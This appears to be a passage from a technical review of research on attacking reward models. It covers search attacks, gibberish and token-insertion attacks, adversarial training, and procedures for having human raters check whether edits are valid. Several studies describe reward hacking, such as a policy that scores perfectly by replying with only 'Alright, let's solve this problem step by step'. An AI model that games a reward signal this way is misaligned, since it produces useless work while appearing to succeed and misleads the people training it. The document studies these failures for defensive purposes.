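Zang and colleagues took pairs from another benchmark, RM-Bench, and applied five edits to the prompts and five to the responses. The table shows how many of the 26 models had a significant fall in confidence on chat prompts.

| Edit | Applied to | Models with a significant fall |
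|---|---|---|
| Translation | Responses | 22 |
| Synonyms | Responses | 20 |
| Random web link | Prompt | 13 |
| Random username | Prompt | 12 |
| Typos | Prompt | 11 |
| Translation, expansion and Markdown | Responses | 11 |
| Markdown layout | Responses | 9 |
| Expansion | Responses | 4 |
| Spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| Quotation marks | Prompt | 2 |

The researchers conclude that style changes in responses are a greater risk than noise in prompts, and that many reward models may rely more on surface wording than on meaning. For the Skywork model, as in *reWordBench*, rewording does more damage than typos, and typos do more than spacing. Synonyms had an effect size of 0.435, typos 0.228, and spaces around punctuation 0.147, which was not significant.

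The link and username results are the most convincing, because a random string at the end of a prompt leaves both responses untouched and hardly changes the question. The edits to responses are less reliable. In one of the paper's examples, the original response correctly works out that if a month starts on a Monday, the 23rd is a Tuesday, but the expanded version makes an arithmetic error and concludes that it is a Wednesday. In the synonym example, the original response describes a Danish pork dish as "roast beef", and the edited version removes the mistake. A good reward model should change its confidence in both cases, because the first edit makes a response worse and the second makes one better.

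The permutation test can't detect this problem. It shows that a fall in confidence is systematic, but an edit that systematically damages good responses will also cause a systematic fall. Testing more pairs doesn't help, because it only makes the result more significant.

The audit also counts only falls in confidence as a weakness. When responses gained a Markdown layout, the newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B became more confident in the chosen response, with an effect size of −0.489, which is a larger shift than most of the falls in the table.

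Only 16 of the 260 tests on code showed a significant fall, compared with 107 on chat, and the researchers describe reward models as robust in objective subjects. That holds for these ten edits, but not necessarily for other kinds. The Skywork model from *reWordBench* had no significant falls on code in the audit, yet misleading comments cut its accuracy on code from 93% to 22%.

Zang and colleagues also tested whether their measure predicts how well a reward model works in training. They took five reward models with low effect sizes and five with high ones, and used each to train two chatbots, one on clean data and one on data with the same kinds of edit. GPT-5 compared the two chatbots' answers. The higher a reward model's effect size, the worse the chatbot trained on edited data tended to do against the clean one, with a rank correlation of −0.881 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).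 The change in ranking accuracy had a correlation of only −0.261 with the same outcome, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models.

This is good evidence that confidence contains useful information that rankings discard. But the comparison slightly favors effect size, because the researchers picked the ten models from the two ends of the effect-size scale, which tends to strengthen any correlation with it. The simpler measure didn't get the same advantage, because they didn't also pick models with especially large and small changes in accuracy.

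## Searching for edits that raise the score of a worse response

Fixed edits show how a reward model handles typical changes to a text. In RLHF, however, one rare edit that raises the score can matter more than thousands that don't, because training reinforces it. A search attack imitates this process by repeatedly editing the rejected response and keeping the edits that raise its score, until it scores higher than the unedited chosen response or the search budget runs out.

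### The search and its results

Tamber and colleagues ran this kind of search on reward models they had trained from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They drew 100 prompts from the *RewardBench 2* benchmark (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Each prompt comes with one chosen and three rejected responses, so they had 300 rejected responses to attack.

They used a beam search, which develops several versions of a text at once. At each step, the search makes 16 variants of each of 16 current versions and scores all 256. It then keeps the best 16, up to 8 of which can come from the previous step. The search runs for at most 512 steps, so it can score up to 131,072 variants of a single response. They set no limit on edit distance and did not require the variants to stay similar in meaning to the original.

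The researchers repeated the search with three kinds of edit. The table shows the results for a reward model with ordinary training.

| Kind of edit | How it works | Success rate | Average steps, with failures | Average steps, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String edits | Insert, delete or swap characters; duplicate, delete or swap words | 93.3% | 97.9 | 68 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | Replace tokens, using the model's internal calculations to guess which replacements will raise the score | 95.3% | 93.8 | 73 |
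| Language-model swaps | Replace words or tokens with suggestions from a model that fills gaps in text | 99.3% | 48.6 | 45 |

The published averages count every failed attack as 512 steps, so the last column averages only the successful attacks. For string edits, 280 of the 300 attacks succeeded. The 20 failures account for 10,240 of the 29,370 total steps, which leaves 19,130 for the successes, or about 68 each.

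The difference is larger for reward models that resist the attack. With the strongest training against string edits, the published average is 408 steps, but successful attacks took only about 161 on average. This lower average excludes responses on which the attack failed. The published average includes them but understates how many steps they would have needed. Readers need the success rate to interpret either average.

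These edits can add up to a large change. Each search step adds at most one edit, so 48.6 steps could change almost a quarter of the words in a 200-word response, more than twice what a 10% limit would allow. The paper also includes a longer attack on a harmful response, in which the search needed 4,295 string edits to the last three of the response's eight steps. That is more than eight times the cap in the main experiment, and the edits left those steps barely readable.

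Larger reward models were not reliably harder to attack. Tamber and colleagues also tested three sizes of a newer Skywork model. String edits succeeded on 86.0% of responses for the 1-billion-parameter version, 57.3% for the 3-billion-parameter version and 84.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

### How the search budget changes the result

A small search can make a vulnerable model look robust. Tamber and colleagues showed this with retrievers, which score how relevant a passage is to a search query. They attacked an ordinary retriever and one trained heavily to resist string edits, first with a smaller search and then with the full one. The smaller search used 8 versions, 8 variants of each and 128 steps, so it could score up to 8,192 variants, one-sixteenth as many as the full search.

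| Retriever | Success rate, smaller search | Success rate, full search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Trained against string edits | 9.28% | 78.01% |

The training reduced successful attacks by 87% when measured with the smaller search, but by only 22% with the full search. The researchers did not repeat this comparison on reward models. The strongest training against string edits lowered the success rate on the reward model to 29.7%, so a still larger search might raise it again.

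Tamber and colleagues inserted unrelated sentences into chosen responses without searching for ones that worked, and only 2.33% of the insertions raised the ordinary reward model's score. If each insertion had an independent 2.33% chance of raising the score, an attacker who tried 100 sentences would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that worked. The true figure would be lower because some responses are more vulnerable than others, but still far above 2.33%.

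People can disagree about what budget is realistic. In the researchers' own RLHF runs, the reward model scored roughly 330,000 responses over about 640 training steps, each with 128 prompts and 4 responses per prompt. A full search can score 40% as many variants of a single response. No policy explores one response so thoroughly, but a policy can apply what it learns on one prompt to every other prompt, while each search starts from scratch. A tester can avoid choosing one budget by plotting the success rate against the number of variants scored.

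### Whether the edited response is still worse

The success criterion compares only the two scores, which Tamber and colleagues present as an advantage because nobody has to define a bad response. But they didn't check whether the edited responses were still worse. They concede only that many of the score increases after a single language-model swap may be "contextually valid". It is therefore unclear how many full attacks succeeded by improving the response, though the kinds of errors in the benchmark's original rejected responses give some clues.

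Some rejected responses are one small edit from being correct. One part of RewardBench 2 uses prompts with a precise instruction, such as "Answer without the letter u", and the rejected responses break it. If a response contains a single "u", deleting that character makes it comply. Malik and colleagues also checked that following the instruction had not made the chosen response worse in other ways, so a repaired response might be just as good as the chosen one. For the factual prompts, they asked language models to make subtle errors, and changing one name or date could correct some of these. Changing one digit may also correct a wrong answer in mathematics.

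Prompts like these probably make up a minority of the 100. Reward models do badly on precise instructions and mathematics, so requiring every model to rank a prompt correctly before editing removes many prompts of those kinds. If the surviving prompts had the same mix of categories as those Skywork's 3-billion-parameter model ranks correctly, its benchmark scores suggest that roughly 5 in 100 would test precise instructions, 9 mathematics and 25 factual accuracy. Most of the rest would test whether a response stays on topic or handles a harmful request properly, and those failures usually take more than one edit to fix.

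Harmful requests are different because damaging a harmful response can make it better. Garbled dangerous instructions are less useful to someone who wants to follow them, so part of the rise in score is justified. The garbled response is still worse than a clear refusal, so ranking it above the refusal is an error.

In one example from the paper, the search raised a rejected response's score partly by making it more like a refusal. The prompt asks for a guide to building a generator of racial slurs, the chosen response refuses, and the rejected one gives eight steps. After 195 language-model swaps in the last three steps, the rejected response outscored the refusal. By then, those steps included an instruction to make the generator "almost useless" and a warning that racist content was illegal. The first five steps were intact, so the refusal was still the better reply.

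Such improvements can't explain the main result, because string edits rarely improve a response and yet succeeded 93.3% of the time. Improvements could, however, explain part of the advantage of language-model swaps, which produce more readable text. They also make it harder to judge the effect of training. After the strongest training against gradient-guided swaps, those swaps succeeded on 42.0% of responses and string edits on 30.3%, but language-model swaps still succeeded on 89.7%. The training may not have carried over to readable edits, or some of the edited responses may have improved, in which case a good reward model should still score them higher.

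Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, require an altered response to remain clearly good or clearly bad, and they ask two language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, to confirm it. They start with a language model that tends to write good responses and steer it towards ones that the reward model scores low, rather than limiting the distance from an original. To find bad responses with wrongly high scores, they steer a model that tends to write bad responses towards ones that the reward model scores high. Random edits also produced bad responses with high scores, but they largely failed to produce good responses with low ones. A similar check by a language model would take little compute to run on 300 attacked responses, although people would need to check its judgments.

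### Training against edits, and why paraphrases helped so little

Tamber and colleagues then trained new reward models to resist the attacks. For each response in the training data, they made one edited version and added a penalty if the edited version scored higher than the original. The penalty doesn't apply when the score falls, so the model can still give damaged text a lower score. For paraphrases, they instead penalized any difference between the two scores, much as Wu and colleagues did. The table gives results at medium training strength, with the average number of steps in brackets and failures again counted as 512 steps.

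| Training | String edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| String edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
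| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

The combined method leaves out paraphrases and adds small shifts to the numbers that represent each token inside the model. It lowered average accuracy on unedited responses only slightly, from 63.3% with ordinary training to 62.9% across two benchmarks. But an ordinary Skywork model of the same size was about as hard to attack, at 57.3%, 68.3% and 89.7% for the three kinds of edit. As far as Tamber and colleagues know, Skywork was not trained against attacks, but it was trained on 26 million preference pairs. More data may therefore improve robustness as much as training against attacks does.

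Paraphrase training barely changed the search's success rates, although it had roughly halved the drop in accuracy from fixed edits on some of Wu and colleagues' prompts. These results are compatible because a fixed edit tests one change, while a search tries many and keeps the worst. Suppose one candidate edit in 1,000 raises the score enough to reverse a ranking, and training reduces this to one in 2,000. A test that makes one random edit per response would record half as many failures. But among 131,072 candidates, about 66 would still work, down from 131, so a search would almost always succeed and would just take about twice as long. The real search combines many edits instead of looking for one, but the pattern is similar. The success rate for string edits fell by less than a percentage point, while the average number of steps rose by almost a third.

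Even that gain is uncertain, because more paraphrase training helped less. Lighter training lowered the success rate of string edits to 86.3%, while heavier training left it at 92.3%.

The training texts may also have been too unlike the attacks, since paraphrases are fluent and most edits in these searches produce garbled text. Wu and colleagues expected attacks aimed at a particular model to do more damage than their fixed edits. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that its repair method worked less well on instability from paraphrasing than from inserted patterns, probably because paraphrasing also affects the internal features that carry legitimate meaning. A reward model may therefore need different remedies for reworded and garbled text.

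### Failures that small edits don't reach

Tight limits make an edit more likely to be valid, but they restrict the test to texts close to the original. *Reward Under Attack* shows how much such a test can miss. The study tested process reward models, which score the steps of a mathematical solution, in this case from 0 to 1.

The rewording test used two 7-billion-parameter models, one from Skywork and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. GPT-4o rephrased, lengthened, shortened or reordered the solutions. The average score moved by no more than 0.04 for any of these edits, and the vast majority of individual scores moved by less than 0.1. These results may slightly overstate the models' stability. GPT-4o checked every rewording, but the researchers inspected a pair by hand only if its score had moved by more than 0.5, so they could remove a faulty rewording that caused a large change but miss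 one that caused a small change.

The same models were less consistent when an edit corrupted the reasoning. Adding a false assumption lowered the Qwen model's score by an average of 0.78 but the Skywork model's by only 0.15. Some small drops may be reasonable, because the printed example adds an unjustified assumption to a solution without showing that it affects the result.

Next, the researchers searched for a sequence of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of wrong solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. They added the tokens without changing the original solution. The table shows the averages over eight solutions.

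| Process reward model | Score without added tokens | Best score with added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.352 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.658 | 0.437 |

The 100 tokens that fooled the smallest model also raised its average score from 0.305 to 0.924 on eight solutions from the following year's competition. The study didn't run the rewording test on this model, so it doesn't show a single model passing that test and failing this one. The larger Skywork model did fairly well on both.

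The search failed to raise the Qwen model's scores, which ended up lower than they had started. This is weak evidence that the model resists such edits, because the search may have missed ones that would work. The next experiment showed that the model could be exploited. The researchers trained a small language model to maximize the Qwen model's score, and within 100 training steps the score reached a perfect 1.0 while the share of correct answers fell to 0%. The trained model had learned to reply only, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which the reward model did not penalize because it contains no mathematical error.

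A tester who only rewords worked solutions would never try that reply, because it requires deleting the whole solution. Another policy, trained with the smallest Skywork model as the reward, exploited a different weakness by producing elaborate but wrong solutions that scored above 0.8, while its accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%.

Rewording still helped explain why the second policy scored so well. Its solutions to new problems averaged 0.641, up from 0.246 before training. The average fell to 0.472 after GPT-4o rephrased the solutions. The researchers attribute this drop of 0.169, or 43% of the 0.395 gain, to style and the rest of the gain to content. But little of the rest can reflect better mathematics, because the policy's accuracy hardly improved during training.

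This fall is also much larger than the average drop of 0.02 that rephrasing caused in the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's scores for ordinary solutions. The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ in size. Still, a reward model that is stable on benchmark texts can be unstable on the texts that training produces, which suggests running paraphrase tests on the output of a policy trained against the reward model as well as on ordinary responses.

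### Attacks that start without an original response

The gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues goes further from normal text than any of these. It also worked on a second Skywork reward model, built on Qwen, where two versions of the attack produced gibberish that averaged 14.81 and 16.86, compared with 8.12 for GPT-5's answers. Before training, the attacker's scrambled output averaged −18.15 on the original target, and only about 1% of it outscored GPT-5's answers.

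In one version of the attack, cutting the gibberish from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 lowered its average score from above 30 to about 7, well below GPT-5's average. A tester who examined only the shorter texts would not have seen how high the score could go.

For very short responses, a tester can score every possible response instead of searching. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ranks every possible one-token response to a prompt on ten reward models. This rules out missing a failure because too few responses were tried, but it quickly becomes impractical for longer responses because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length.

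*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case for dropping the original response. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues argue that small wording changes rarely make a reward model disagree with a reliable judge. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores high and a second reward model scores low. They count an attack as successful only if the target prefers the attacking response to an ordinary one and the judge prefers the ordinary one. They compared Adv-RM with TextFooler's synonym swaps, using four human raters and 50 examples per method.

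| Reward model | TextFooler | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 19.6% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 13.2% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion parameters | 17.9% | 78.9% |

TextFooler's success rates are low compared with the 99.3% that Tamber and colleagues achieved with word swaps, partly because it was allowed far fewer attempts. Bukharin and colleagues picked the best of 50 or 100 variants per response (the paper gives both numbers), while Tamber and colleagues' beam search could score over a thousand times as many. The goals also differ. Tamber and colleagues start with a response that is already worse and only have to raise its score, whereas in the TextFooler test the edit has to make an ordinary response worse while raising its score.

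That second goal excludes some real errors. If a synonym swap raises the score by two points without changing the quality, the reward model has made a mistake, but the attack fails because the judge sees no loss of quality. The low rates therefore show that gentle edits seldom make a response clearly worse, but not that the reward models scored those edits correctly.

Adv-RM's successful attacks reveal failures that a synonym test would miss. The Skywork model could give high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, and the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with nonsense in the middle. The largest model sometimes rewarded text without punctuation. A tester could turn this last failure into a fixed edit, removing the punctuation from both responses in a preference pair, and use it to test other models with little compute.

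The method depends on the second reward model to recognize a bad response, so it can miss errors that both models share. Two rounds of attack and retraining also raised the total compute to about three times that of ordinary RLHF.

A failure found under tight limits is real if the edit was valid. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence about the model, because the result applies only to texts that the allowed edits and the search could reach. Tight limits can therefore make a reward model look less brittle than it is, even when every edit is valid.

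### Whether resistance to edits helps in RLHF

Testing small edits would have little practical value if a policy always found some other way to exploit the reward model. Tamber and colleagues checked this by training 8-billion-parameter policies on two kinds of reward model, one with ordinary training and one with the combined training against edits and inserted text. Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, judging each pair in both orders.

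With a weaker penalty for departing from the original language model, the judge preferred the policy from the combined reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the other policy in 42.6%, with ties in the rest. With a stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Excluding ties, the win rate with the weaker penalty was 52%. Both differences were statistically significant but small.

The token probabilities of policies trained with the combined reward models also tended to stay closer to the original language model's, which fits the idea that these policies had found fewer easy ways to raise their scores. Better accuracy can't fully explain the benefit. A reward model with stronger combined training was slightly worse than the ordinary one at predicting human choices in held-out training data, yet its policy won by a similar margin.

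These results support testing and training with edits, but they don't show how much the text edits contributed on their own, because the combined method also included the shifts inside the model and the researchers did not train policies with each ingredient separately. The judge was also a language model, so it could share some of the reward models' preferences.

Training on responses from a less constrained search can also help. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 Adv-RM examples to a reward model's training data. RLHF then improved the policy for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The two studies used different data and measures of success, so they don't show which kind of training protects a policy better.

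## Checking edits with human raters and correcting the success rate

An attack can miss a model's errors if the limits on edits are too tight, while loose limits make the model look more brittle than it is. The success rate counts every edit that passed the filters and changed the model's output, including edits that should change it. When researchers asked people to read the edited texts, they found that such edits accounted for much of the reported success of well-known attacks on classifiers, and sometimes nearly all of it. The same check works for reward models, but the raters have to answer a different question.

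### Ratings of two leading attacks

For each dataset, Morris and colleagues randomly sampled 100 successful edits from TextFooler and 100 from GeneticAttack. Ten paid online raters judged each edit. They saw the original and edited text side by side, in random order, with the differing characters highlighted. They rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70.

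The wording of the question affects the result. Earlier evaluations often asked how similar the two texts were, and people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Highlighting the changed words also helps. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) argue in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that raters who compare two long documents differing in a few words won't bother with the details.

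Even with a clear question, an average of only about 5 of the 10 raters chose the most common answer for an edit, so one person's rating is weak evidence about that edit.

The edits also damaged the grammar. LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

### Filters tuned to the raters

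Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters to match human judgments. They asked raters whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, and used the answers to choose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between word vectors. Keeping that minimum fixed, they generated edits at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, had people rate 100 edits at each, and chose 0.98. They also rejected any edit in which LanguageTool found a new error.

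| Dataset | Average rating, before / after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 / 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 / 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 / 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Entailment, image captions | Not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Entailment, mixed genres | Not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

One film review mentions "some clever bits". The original attack changed "bits" to "smithereens", the tightened one changed it to "traits", and both edits flipped the classifier's label. On ten randomly chosen film-review sentences, the original attack succeeded nine times and the tightened one succeeded only on this sentence.

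To find out which filter did the most, the researchers removed one at a time.

| Filter removed | Film-review sentences | Business reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 5.3% | 13.9% |
| Grammar check | 11.6% | 5.8% | 15.0% |
| Sentence similarity | 28.7% | 22.9% | 45.0% |
| Word similarity | 52.9% | 74.6% | 87.1% |

The word threshold mattered most. Without it, the attack on long film reviews succeeded slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even with the strict sentence threshold of 0.98 in place. On single sentences, the sentence threshold still stopped almost half of the attacks. This fits the earlier calculation that a threshold for a whole text weakens as the text gets longer.

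The same study compared search methods and traced TextFooler's reported lead over GeneticAttack to looser constraints. On film-review sentences, TextFooler's search succeeded 91.1% of the time under TextFooler's loose constraints, and GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95.0% of the time. Under the tightened constraints, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by about 80 points, compared with at most 4 points for changing the search. However, TextFooler's search needs far fewer queries.

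The success rates measured under tightened thresholds are not the true rates of valid attacks. Hauser and colleagues object that thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 also discard edits that people accept, and Berger and colleagues found that a word threshold of 0.9 leaves most words with no permitted replacement. The success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% because the stricter thresholds removed both bad and good edits, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

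### How bad word swaps add up

Rating swaps one by one avoids having to choose a threshold. Hauser and colleagues took 100 word swaps from each of four attacks on BERT classifiers and showed raters each swap with a little of the surrounding text. They counted a swap as valid if its average rating was at least 5 on a 7-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved. About 24% of TextFooler's swaps were valid, compared with 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

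Most successful attacks change several words, and the researchers call an attack valid only if every swap in it is valid. If each swap independently has a 24% chance of being valid, an attack with two swaps is valid about 6% of the time and one with three swaps about 1.4% of the time. After weighting by how many swaps each attack made, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes and about 1% of BAE's were valid.

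They think these estimates are optimistic because readers grow less tolerant as changes accumulate. However, multiplying the rates could also make the estimates too low. Suppose half of the texts have good synonyms, with a 48% chance that each swap is valid, and the other half have none. The average is still 24% per swap, but 11.5% of two-swap attacks would be valid instead of 6%.

Many of the swaps are poor because they use a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to speak well of something. "Urge" is a synonym of "recommend" only in another sense, but an attack called PWWS would include it as a candidate, because PWWS takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet without checking which sense applies. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that PWWS had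 swapped in 4,140 news items. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, and 75.4% belonged to a different sense. The attack's success rate was 57.25%.

Software assigned the word senses in that study, so some of the counts will be wrong. A wrong-sense synonym also doesn't necessarily justify a change in the classifier's label, because a sports report with one odd word is still a sports report. A drop in a reward model's score is easier to justify, since an odd word does make a response worse.

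*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) used human annotators to vet whole edited texts for a benchmark of language understanding. It reports that vetting removed more than 85% of the successes of most attacks and left every attack with a success rate below 11%. Vetting also removed edits on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the rejected edits may have been valid.

Language models that rewrite whole sentences have the same problem. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked two such models to reword false claims so that an automatic fact-checker would no longer reject them. One claim was that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010. Mistral-7B's rewrite gave the correct year, 2007, and added a second, unsupported date. The fact-checker changed its verdict, and the usual measure counted this as a successful attack.

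When told to drop or weaken details, Mistral-7B had a success rate of 78.40% against one fact-checker, but only 0.27% when the rewrite also had to keep the original false claim. A similarity filter hardly helped with the same kind of rewrite by GPT-4.1. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.65 lowered the success rate from 41.07% to 40.27%, while the rate for valid rewrites was 2.13%.

Removing invalid rewrites also changed which attacker looked stronger. With complex rewrites against another fact-checker, Mistral-7B succeeded 90.03% of the time and GPT-4.1 57.10%. When only valid rewrites were counted, the rates fell to 15.11% and 51.66%. A search for attacks on a reward model would get the same kind of undeserved credit if it raised a rejected response's score by correcting the response's mistake.

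### Why bad edits are common among successes

As the earlier similarity filter example showed, the few invalid edits that a filter passes can make up most of an attack's successes, because the tested model reverses its ranking on them more often than on valid edits. Suppose 5% of the edits that pass a filter are invalid, and the reward model reverses its ranking on 60% of the invalid edits, often correctly, and on 2% of the valid ones. The results for 1,000 edits are as follows.

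| | Edits | Rankings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 50 | 30 |
| Valid | 950 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 49 |

Invalid edits account for 30 of the 49 reversals, or 61%, although they are only 5% of the edits. In general, if i is the invalid share of the edits, a the reversal rate on invalid edits and b the rate on valid ones, then

invalid share of reversals = i × a / (i × a + (1 − i) × b).

Reducing the invalid share of the edits from 5% to 1% greatly lowers the invalid share of the reversals, but 23% of the reported successes are still invalid.

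A spot check of random edits therefore can't establish that the successful ones preserve meaning. A tester who read 20 of the 1,000 edits would expect to find one bad edit and might conclude that the filter works well. A search that keeps the edits with the largest effect on the score makes the imbalance worse, because changing a fact usually moves a good reward model's score further than a neutral rewording.

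### What is known about reward models

All the success rates so far come from attacks on classifiers and fact-checkers. No one appears to have published the same experiment on reward models, tuning the filters to human raters and then measuring how far the success rate falls.

In the closest work, Bukharin and colleagues compare their own attack with TextFooler. Their human raters didn't know which method had produced each response and could say that two responses were similar in quality. The researchers also had two language models judge the responses, counting a preference only if the judge repeated it with the order reversed. The table lists TextFooler's success rates with these judges alongside the rates from human raters given earlier.

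| Reward model | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 19.6% | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 13.2% | 27% | 1% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion parameters | 17.9% | 38% | 2% |

For the Skywork model, the measured success rate is 2% with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and 56% with Llama. The standard errors are at most 6 points, so chance can't explain the gap. DeepSeek-R1 may have penalized awkward synonyms that Llama missed or accepted. Human raters fell in between, and a tester who had used only one of the language models would not have known how far its judgments were from the human ones.

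Language-model judges can also share a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three of them on pairs in which one response flatters the user more. The judges preferred the more flattering response roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. If an attack adds flattery, such a judge may approve edits that people would not.

Some recent work on rewards includes a quality check in its definition of a successful attack. *RubricArmor* (2026) attacks rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade responses during training. An attack counts only if the response earns full marks and a separate judge confirms that a defect substantially lowers its quality. The second condition excludes high-scoring responses without such a defect, but its reliability depends on the judge.

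### A rating procedure for reward models

Asking raters whether an edit preserves meaning, as Morris and colleagues did, is not enough for a reward model, because an edit can preserve a response's meaning and still make it worse. Raters should see the prompt with the original and edited responses, unlabeled and in random order, and say which is better or whether they are about equally good.

A separate question can then cover meaning. Raters see both texts with the differences highlighted and say whether the changes alter a fact, a number, an instruction or a degree of certainty. They should answer the quality question first, because highlighting draws attention to details that a user might overlook. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), the 378 participants identified only 52.38% of the exact words that attacks had altered.

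The two responses to compare depend on what the test assumes:

| Test | Comparison for the raters | The edit is valid if |
|---|---|---|
| The score should not change | Original and edited response | They are about equally good |
| Both responses get the same edit | Edited chosen and edited rejected response | The chosen one is still better |
| A search raises the rejected response | Untouched chosen and edited rejected response | The chosen one is still better |
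| A search lowers the chosen response | Original and edited chosen response | The edited one is no worse |

The last condition is stricter than necessary. If the edit made the chosen response slightly worse but left it better than the rejected one, a reversed ranking is still an error. Raters can settle these cases by comparing the edited chosen response with the rejected one.

Raters need the option of a tie. Without it, three people who see no difference between two responses still have to pick one, and their guesses always produce a majority. A tie option reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If each of five raters independently calls two equally good responses a tie 64% of the time and otherwise picks one at random, at least three will still pick the same response for about 9% of such pairs.

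The sample should mix edits that failed to change the model's output with edits that succeeded. The failed edits help show how many invalid edits pass the filter, and they also reveal the opposite error, where an edit ruined a response but the score didn't change.

Raters also have to recognize mistakes. Few people will notice that a dose is wrong or that a proof has a gap, so raters need a reference answer and time to look things up. Morris and colleagues suggest mixing in some easy items with known answers and rejecting the work of people who do badly on them. For reward models, a good item would be a response paired with a copy that contains an obviously wrong number.

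### Deciding what counts as "no worse"

A tester may also want to know whether a class of edits, such as synonym swaps, leaves quality unchanged on average. Before collecting any ratings, the tester should choose the largest loss in quality that would count as negligible. Finding no significant difference between the originals and the edited versions doesn't establish that quality is unchanged, because a small enough sample will rarely show a significant difference.

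Suppose the tester sets this margin at 10 percentage points. Raters see 300 pairs, one rater per pair. They prefer the original in 20% of pairs and the edited response in 16%, and call the rest ties. The net preference for the original is 4 points. If p is the share who prefer the original and q the share who prefer the edited version, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p + q − (p − q)²) / n] = √[(0.36 − 0.0016) / 300] ≈ 0.035.

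The 95% interval therefore runs from about −3 to 11 points. The difference is not significant, but the interval extends past the margin, so the tester can't yet call the edits harmless. With 600 pairs and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −1 to 9 points, and the edits would pass.

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the margin into a difference in reward. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, a net preference of 10 percentage points means the original wins 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. If edits within this margin lower a calibrated model's reward by 2 on average, the model is too sensitive to them. Fixing the margin beforehand prevents the tester from choosing one that gives a favorable result.

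### Correcting the success rate

Suppose an attack replaces words in the chosen response until it scores below the rejected one. It succeeds on 200 of 500 preference pairs, a success rate of 40%. The tester draws 100 of the 200 successes at random, and the raters judge the edited response to be no worse than the original in 45 of them. The corrected rate is

40% × 45/100 = 18%.

With a sample of 100, the standard error of the valid share is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or about 5 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 35% to 55%. Multiplying both ends by 40% gives a corrected success rate of about 14% to 22%. Accounting for sampling error in the 500 pairs hardly widens this range.

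If an automatic judge replaces the raters, its mistakes need a further correction. Cen and colleagues compared their automatic validity check with human labels on 400 rewrites. Their figures imply that the check accepted 94.4% of the valid rewrites and 18.2% of the invalid ones. If a judge with these error rates had accepted 45% of the successes, the true valid share would be

(0.45 − 0.182) / (0.944 − 0.182) ≈ 35%,

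and the corrected success rate would be 14% instead of 18%. The tester should measure the judge's error rates on successful edits, because a search may favor the kinds of edit that the judge gets wrong. The 400 rewrites included unsuccessful ones.

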